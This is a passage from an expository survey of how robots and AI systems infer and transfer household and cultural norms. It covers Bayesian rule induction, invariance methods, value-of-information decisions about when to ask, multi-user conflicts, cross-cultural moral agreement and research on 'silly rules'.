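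Grouping people by their answers avoids the need for such predictors. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask each person which of two courses of action they prefer and which better serves each value on a list. Their algorithm uses the answers about values to learn what each value means in practice, and it applies the same meanings to everyone because it assumes that nearly everyone in the society agrees on them. It then uses the overall preferences to sort people into clusters that weigh the values differently.

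That assumption is reasonable within a profession such as medicine, the example given, but riskier across countries. Brazilians and Britons, for instance, disagreed about which value "living your own life" expresses. A newcomer also has to answer questions before the system can choose a cluster. The tests so far use simulated societies.

The weights people give to values can be hard to learn even if everyone agrees on what the values mean. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) simulates drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The values tend to favour the same routes, so a driver's choices give little evidence of which value matters most to that driver.

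With any of these models, a new person may also fit none of the profiles. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) points out that developers who train one reward model for each known type of person have to collect new data and retrain when a new type appears. It proposes a model that instead adapts to a few examples of the new person's choices.

### Inferring the rules of a new community

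A robot may not be able to derive a convention from values it already knows. It can still carry over a way of learning conventions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, give a newcomer a list of possible rules and a model of what people would do in their own interest. The newcomer assumes that everyone in the community follows the same rules, and raises its confidence in a rule when people act as if it held:

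$$P(\nu \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu), \qquad P(a \mid \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(a)}$$

Here $\nu$ is a possible rule, $a$ is an observed action and $Q^{\nu}(a)$ is how good the action is for someone who accepts the rule.

Suppose a hungry boy waits for his grandmother to start eating. If his family has an "oldest first" rule, he will wait 90% of the time; otherwise, he will wait 30% of the time. A robot watching him starts with a 5% belief in the rule. Each time he waits, the odds of the rule triple, so the belief reaches 93% after five dinners and 97% after six. If he starts first at the seventh dinner, the odds fall to a seventh and the belief drops to 85%. His hunger matters because a boy who isn't hungry might wait anyway.

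The researchers tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river that gets polluted. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as "clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, if you are a cleaner". A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible rules. On average it learned 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. It therefore believed in about four real rules and nine false ones. Some of the false ones were harmless variants, such as the cleaning rule with a different dirt threshold.

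The newcomer made other mistakes that would cause trouble in a home. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples but often struggled to catch up with him, so the newcomer often concluded that there was no such duty. The cleaner kept the river from ever getting more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer also concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was dirtier than that. A household robot might similarly decide that a tired parent has no duty to read bedtime stories or, having never seen anyone open an umbrella indoors, that the family bans it.

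More observation did not fix this. Between a quarter of the way through and the end, the share of real rules the newcomer had learned rose from 25% to 83%, but the share of its beliefs that were correct fell from 47% to 32%. The method also cannot find a rule that is missing from its list, and it assumes that everyone shares the same rules, which is not true in a family that disagrees about them.

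Language models do not need a list of possible rules, because they can put one into words themselves. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can learn rules in simulated places such as a café. The 50 rules are arbitrary, so a model cannot succeed by recalling familiar customs. A rule might forbid a particular door or require a zigzag queue. The model spends 200 steps among other agents, and a red X marks anyone who breaks the rule. The model then has to complete new tasks without breaking it.

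Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of the tests and in 51.3% when the layout was new, so what it learned mostly carried over to another room. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of the tests, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. This comparison uses the same model and tasks, so it is better evidence than the household robot benchmarks that inferring a rule is harder than following one.

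The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that contradicted this belief go unpenalized, but revised the belief only after it was penalized itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer learned without any penalties. Families would not welcome a robot that had to offend them before it learned each rule. They may also correct it late, politely or not at all, whereas NormGym's penalties are immediate and public.

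### Looking for what stays constant

A feature that predicts people's choices equally well everywhere is more likely to be what they care about. Suppose a grandmother and her grandson eat together in two homes, and in each home the older person gets the first bowl 90% of the time. In the first home she sits by the window at 95% of meals, and in the second at 60%. The person by the window then gets the first bowl 86% of the time in the first home and 58% in the second. Age predicts equally well in both, so a robot learning whom to serve first should rely on age.

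*Invariant risk minimization* turns this idea into a training method. Ordinary training reduces the total error over all environments. The new method adds a penalty for each environment $e$:

$$\min_{f} \sum_{e} \left( L_e(f) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w}\, L_e(w \cdot f)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 \right)$$

$L_e$ is the error in one environment. The penalty is large if multiplying the model's predictions by some number $w$ would reduce the error there, and zero if no such adjustment would reduce the error in any environment. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

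Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, applied this to inverse reinforcement learning. For each of five simulated walking robots, they learned rewards from ten demonstrations, then changed the robot's body and retrained it with those rewards. When they changed the body mass, the penalty improved performance for three robots and did not reduce it for the other two. But they chose the best penalty strengths separately for each robot, which a developer could not do without knowing the true reward in the new setting.

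These methods also assume that all the demonstrators share the same underlying goal, and treat differences between them as distractions. This suits a robot that is learning to walk. With families from different cultures, though, the methods would discard the serving order along with the chair by the window. What remains may be safe to carry to a new home, but the robot would still have to learn the serving order there.

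Invariant risk minimization has had a mixed record elsewhere. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for simple linear models, the number of environments needed grows in proportion to the number of environment-specific features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that several predictors can be invariant at once, and that the one that performs best in training may do badly in a new environment. For example, data from two homes in Seoul cannot show that "oldest first" is a Korean rule if both homes follow it.

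Experiments with ordinary prediction tasks are also discouraging. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as or better than prominent methods for generalising to new settings. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no special training objective significantly beat ordinary training, and that several did significantly worse in one of two kinds of test. Neither study is about preferences, but both suggest testing any such method against ordinary training first. This includes the method in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), which penalises a recommender system if its outputs differ between environments. The penalty could work against people in those environments if they want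 different things.

Collecting different data seems more promising. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) studied a confound that arises when raters write their own prompts. Raters who care about helpfulness mostly ask for help, and raters who check for harm mostly write provocative prompts. The researchers trained three kinds of reward model on data that always paired each aim with the same type of prompt. On swapped cases, such as a helpfulness rater judging answers to a provocative prompt, all three had just under 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

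All three improved as the training data included more swapped cases. A model trained to ignore the type of prompt improved further, but it still needed some swapped cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend deliberately varying the features when collecting preferences.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes creating artificial examples by having a language model edit answers so that either one relevant quality changes or only something irrelevant does. The language model also has to judge which qualities are relevant. That may be easy for factual accuracy, but a robot in a new culture still needs to find out whether a custom is relevant.

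### Asking for reasons

When two explanations fit everything a person has done, asking the person why they did it can show which is right faster than further observation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that raters explain their choices. Researchers can also ask more structured questions. Re3Culture had people rank the values behind an answer, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have people say which option better serves each value. Another useful question, taken from the moral/conventional task, is whether a rule would still hold elsewhere.

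A robot could combine these by changing one circumstance at a time. After learning that the grandmother gets the first bowl, it could ask:

1. What if she sits in a different chair?
2. What if an older guest is at the table?
3. What if the family is eating at a restaurant?
4. What if the family is visiting friends abroad?

If the family would serve the older guest first, the rule is about age rather than this particular grandmother. The last two answers show how widely the family would apply the rule, but not what the friends would want.

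The survey of everyday norms showed that people cannot always give an accurate reason for a preference. Asking what they would want if a specific detail changed may work better than asking "why?", because they don't have to explain themselves. But their answers are still about imagined situations and can depend on how the question is worded. A robot should therefore treat a stated reason as a prediction and check it against what the family does when the older guest arrives.

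Questions also take up people's time. The 12 participants who taught the utensil preferences each answered 250 questions in a single session, which few families would put up with. Asking about reasons makes sense mainly when the possible explanations lead to different actions and a mistake would matter.

The methods can be combined. For instance, a robot could use partial pooling to find the rules that vary most and then ask about those.

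| Method | What it carries over | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated features | A person's priorities, and how circumstances change what matters | Features that people understand, and dozens of questions about each | The direction of a preference reverses, or the next person reacts differently to the same circumstances |
| Partial pooling | The average, and how much each rule varies | Ratings from several comparable homes | The new home is of a different kind from the old ones |
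| Value profiles chosen by circumstances | A set of profiles and a gate | Recorded circumstances that predict what people want | The relevant circumstance is missing, or a person fits none of the profiles |
| Clusters with shared meanings | What each value means in practice | Answers from each new person about their preferences | People disagree about what a value means |
| Bayesian rule inference | A list of possible rules, and a model of self-interest | Many observations of people who share the same rules | A rule is missing from the list, hard to follow or only apparent |
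| Invariance across environments | Features that predict equally well everywhere | Many varied environments and a shared goal | The environments are too alike, or people's goals differ |
| Deliberately varied comparisons | The features that change people's choices | Someone who knows which features to vary | Nobody thinks of the right feature |
| Asking for reasons | The person's explanation | Time, and questions about concrete changes | People misjudge their own reasons, or the system takes their answers as evidence about others |

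## Deciding what to carry into a new setting

A robot that has estimated how likely a norm is to hold in a new home, for example by partial pooling, still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose a robot worked for a Korean family that expected it to stop the children from eating before their grandmother. It now works for another Korean family and estimates a 0.8 probability that they expect the same. It can apply the norm, not apply it, or ask.

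### Applying, omitting or asking

The best choice depends on what each mistake costs. If the new family has no such expectation, a robot that corrects a child in front of guests embarrasses everyone, which we can count as a cost of 10. If the family does expect it and the robot says nothing, an adult has to speak up instead, at a cost of 2. A question takes some of the family's time and attention, at a cost of 1. If $p$ is the probability that the norm holds, the average costs are:

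$$\text{apply} = (1-p)\times 10 = 2.0 \qquad \text{omit} = p\times 2 = 1.6 \qquad \text{ask} = 1.0$$

The robot should therefore ask. If it couldn't ask, it should say nothing, even though the norm probably holds, because wrongly correcting a child is five times as costly as wrongly staying silent. Changing one number at a time can change the answer:

| | Apply | Omit | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
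| Original case | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Ask |
| Wrongly applying the norm costs 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Apply |
| Wrongly omitting it costs 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Omit |
| Asking costs 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | Omit |
| The norm holds with probability 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | Apply |

The second row could describe bringing the grandmother her bowl first, which would hardly bother a family without the rule. With the original costs, the robot should skip the norm if $p$ is below 0.5, ask if $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.9, and apply the norm if $p$ is above 0.9.

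This is a simple case of weighing the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which should ask a question only if they expect the answer to improve the result enough to justify the burden on the user. Its method takes into account how ambiguous the request is, how bad a wrong action would be and how much effort the user would need to answer.

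The calculation above assumes that the family's answer is correct, but polite hosts may tell a robot to do whatever it likes. If answers are wrong 10% of the time, the average cost of asking rises to 1.36, still the lowest of the options. If they are wrong 20% of the time, it rises to 1.72, and the robot should say nothing. But the robot can use one answer for many meals. Saying nothing at 30 dinners would cost 48 on average if nobody corrected the robot, so it would be worth asking once even if the question were awkward enough to cost 20.

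Acting first can also make sense when people can correct the robot. If the parents can stop it before it has said much, wrongly applying the norm might mean a loss of only 3, and the average loss from applying it would fall to 0.6. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that takes this into account. On the ADAPT benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

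The burden of a question depends on who has to answer it. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 64.9% of checkpoints when it could ask a supervisor for missing information. When the user was a busy executive it should rarely interrupt, it passed 56% but gained more from each question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person helping with several tasks at once. An agent that looks for the answer itself leaves that person more attention for the other tasks. Similarly, a robot could watch one dinner before asking about the rules.

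In practice, the costs are the hardest numbers to get, since ordinary comparisons don't show how strongly people feel.

### Whom to ask when a household disagrees

Anyone in the family can probably tell the robot whether the children wait for their grandmother. Deciding whom to ask is harder with the 11-year-old in the household privacy study. Her mother wanted to send the robot to check on her, and the girl said she would tell it to turn off. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) counts this as a conflict because one person wants an option that another dislikes. Its robot collects arguments from both sides and uses an algorithm to select a winning preference. This method produces a decision, but it could favour whoever argues better.

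The robot first has to know whose views count. *RobotValues* (2026), in its instructions for writing scenes, requires listing everyone the robot's decision materially affects and leaving out people who merely belong to the household. By that test, the daughter counts but a brother away at university probably doesn't.

The robot also needs a way to combine the preferences of the people whose preferences count. Suppose the mother values the visit at +3, the father at +2 and the daughter at −4. The total is +1, so a robot that adds up preferences would go in. If it counted the daughter's preference twice because it is her room, the total would be −3 and it would stay out. It would also stay out if she had a veto, or if it followed the strongest objection.

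*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests alternatives like these to adding everyone's preferences equally. Copyright holders might get a veto over a chatbot that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. One reason to give more weight to the people most affected by a harm is that they often know more about it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat these rules as procedures to judge by how well they serve our aims, not as definitions of what is right. So if the smoke alarm goes off, the robot should check on the daughter whatever she has said.

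### Agreement across cultures as evidence

The cost rule deals with what people will mind, but we may also want to know whether a norm is right. On one view, agreement between cultures is some evidence for a moral claim, much as agreement between witnesses is evidence about a crime. Suppose ten societies independently judge whether an act is wrong, and each has a 60% chance of judging correctly. If all ten say it is wrong, each verdict multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 1.5, so someone who started at even odds should end up about 98% confident that it is.

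The usual reply is that the societies did not judge independently. If they all inherited the judgement from one source, the ten verdicts count as one, and confidence should rise only to 60%. If that source would have produced the same verdict whether or not the act was wrong, confidence should not rise at all. Evolution could be such a source. Anthropological records of 60 societies almost always show approval of cooperation. But groups whose members helped one another probably did better, so people might approve of helping even if moral truth had nothing to do with it.

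Defenders of moral instincts can answer that cooperation is right partly because of its benefits, so an instinct that evolved because of those benefits could still be a good guide. This argument is more convincing for helping one's family than for distrusting strangers, though both instincts might have similar origins.

Cultures could also agree because they share a bias. Many past societies accepted slavery, and the enslaved had little say in what counted as acceptable. Agreement is therefore better evidence for a rule when it includes the people the rule disadvantages. A robot can still use agreement between cultures to predict whether a new family will object, whatever the reason for the agreement.

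In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that a search for shared morality would achieve much. They follow Walzer, who argues that people do not build their local morality on a common human core. People feel violations of purely local rules as strongly as violations of shared ones, and may not notice which of their rules others share. A morality that pleased everyone would be too thin to give much guidance.

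### Whether the Moral Machine should guide policy

People in most countries preferred to spare the young in the Moral Machine's dilemmas, but researchers disagree about whether self-driving cars should act on such preferences. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad said the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive. Others have used its data to propose how cars should decide. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) discusses a method by Noothigattu and colleagues that infers each participant's preferences and combines them into one set. A car would use these to score the possible outcomes and choose the highest-scoring one.

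This method has democratic appeal because it gives the public a say in decisions that engineers would otherwise make. But a minority can take part and still never get what it prefers, like the homes that ranked the handshake last. The fairness analysis in the 2023 paper covers a simplified setting where everyone within a group agrees, but according to the paper, the problems remain when they don't.

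*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the more basic objection that people's preferences are facts about them, and combining such facts does not show what is ethical. Supporters could reply that the combined choice is right because it maximises utility, but participants may have chosen out of personal desire or prejudice instead of judging what would do the most good.

The German Ethics Commission stated in its 2017 guidelines that accident algorithms should not be based on people's personal attributes, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Age is such an attribute, so a car that followed the guidelines could not act on the age preference, one of the strongest in the survey data. The survey would still be useful to regulators, because it suggests which rules the public may find hard to accept.

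### Fitting in with a community

Leibo and colleagues treat appropriate behaviour as fitting in with the conventions of a particular community, which its members maintain by showing approval and disapproval. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. When an airline cancels Martha's connecting flight in Dallas, she phones an old college friend and ends up staying the night. She also has a college friend in Tokyo, but she would not know whether to follow her usual custom there, because a sudden call might be unwelcome, yet he might be hurt to learn that she had been in town and not called.

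On this account, people who disagree deeply can still live together because norms and institutions settle their conflicts, so a society does not need a hidden goal that all its members share. Leibo and colleagues worry that aligning AI with a single set of values would mean imposing one group's values on others. They would let communities adapt their own systems, within standards set by governments. An assistant for comedy writers could then swear while one for kindergarten teachers could not, even if both used the same underlying model.

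Another reason to defer to local norms is that many are arbitrary, and in those cases an outsider has no better rule to offer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that societies often develop opposing standards that work equally well.

But some local norms harm people who have little say in them. The 2024 version of the theory acknowledges this and does not equate "appropriate" with "morally good". It cites research in which women volunteered for unrewarding tasks more often than men, were asked to do them more often, and agreed more often. A robot that sees a daughter-in-law clear the table every evening might start bringing her the dirty plates. It would have correctly learned what the family expects, and the head of the household would confirm it. Even asking the daughter-in-law might not reveal a problem,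 because oppressive norms can shape people's preferences against their own interests, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out.

Robots could also keep a norm going after people have begun to abandon it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of training a system on children's stories, which may contain parenting norms that have gone out of fashion.

Deferring to a norm is easiest to justify when it places only a small burden on people and they can object to it. The order of serving at dinner usually meets both conditions, but the expectation that the daughter-in-law does the chores may meet neither. A robot could follow the serving order and still wash the plates itself instead of leaving them to her.

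### Norms negotiated for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. Preferences would still be useful as evidence. For example, a rater's judgment about which of two answers is more helpful provides information about what helpfulness requires, but may not show which answer the rater would enjoy.

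A general-purpose assistant should be held to the standard of what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't assume that a preference from one context holds in another. It respects the user's deeper values as well as their immediate requests, and it considers other people's interests. A robot in this role would have grounds to object to how a family divides its chores, whereas the theory of appropriateness mainly explains why the family finds the division normal.

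People may not agree on which norms a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which would also save them from negotiating every detail. Where one person's system hardly affects anyone else, each person can have their own. In a home, a robot could make each person's coffee the way they like it, but the family needs a common rule about whether it records conversations in the living room. In such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people can at least agree on minimum standards to prevent the worst outcomes.

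Negotiation does not remove unequal power, and the daughter-in-law may accept a bad arrangement because she depends on the family. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore require the agreement to be fair, and favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject. This protects her better than a vote would, but people disagree about what is fair and reasonable. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also supports role-based standards, and asks how communities with different ideas of a good life can become genuine authors of the models that serve them.

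### Rules with no apparent purpose

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that discarding a convention can be unsafe even when it benefits nobody. Their example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men smoke the feathers, which seems to serve no practical purpose, and on nine trips that ethnographers recorded, they took 402 arrows and used nine. But one man who makes longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers faces mockery and does not socialise with the rest of the village. An AI system that copied only the useful steps would break rules that matter to the Awá.

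The researchers call a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, however much it means to the group. They simulated groups of 100 agents to see whether such rules could be useful. Agents benefited from membership only if more than half of the members were willing to punish rule-breaking. They learned how many were willing by watching what happened when a rule came up, and they could leave at any time. Silly rules gave them more chances to watch without risking a loss from an important rule, though willing punishers lost a little each time they signaled that they would act.

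When members already knew that most others would punish, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them were more likely to collapse. The rules helped when members had become less sure that others would punish and signalling took little effort. If 60% of members were still willing to punish, about 75% of the groups where silly rules made up nine in ten interactions survived the simulation, while groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. If only 40% were willing, which made leaving the better choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

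Silly rules can also give a group practice at enforcement. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of eight agents gathering berries, one kind of which was poisonous but took effect only after 100 steps. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. With a taboo, an agent that ate it changed colour, and the others could earn points by punishing that agent. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry reduced poisoning further. The researchers' explanation is that skill at punishing carries over from one rule to another, whereas agents have to learn to comply with each rule separately.

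The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), found that the benefit tended to be larger in bigger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, though the pattern was uneven. In both lines of research, the agents were simple programs and the researchers supplied the rules. The results show that an arbitrary rule can help a group, but not that any particular human custom does.

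A robot should not carry one family's customs over to the next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect important rules to differ between groups only when there is a reason, whereas silly rules can differ for any reason or none. A robot that ignored this distinction would be too confident that a dress code holds elsewhere and not confident enough that a speed limit does. It would also treat every rule as equally important when it could not follow them all. If dinner is late and the robot has to skip something, it should skip the serving order before the allergen check.

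Useful rules can look silly. Some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when they cook maize, and generally explain it only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. A robot should therefore be slow to drop a rule just because nobody can explain it, especially if the rule concerns food or safety.

A system can also mistake one person's habit for a rule. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model agent in a group that shared its reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol in every message. Other members had harmless quirks, such as using a made-up word. Even with extra components for inferring norms, the newcomer often copied the quirks along with the rule. The researchers then limited its answers to 200 words and gave the others more burdensome quirks,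 such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy pointless actions less when copying is burdensome, but the agents did not become more selective, and in nearly every version they got worse at both doing the task and following the rule. In a home where everyone waits for the grandmother but only her son-in-law hums while waiting, such a system might learn that everyone does both.
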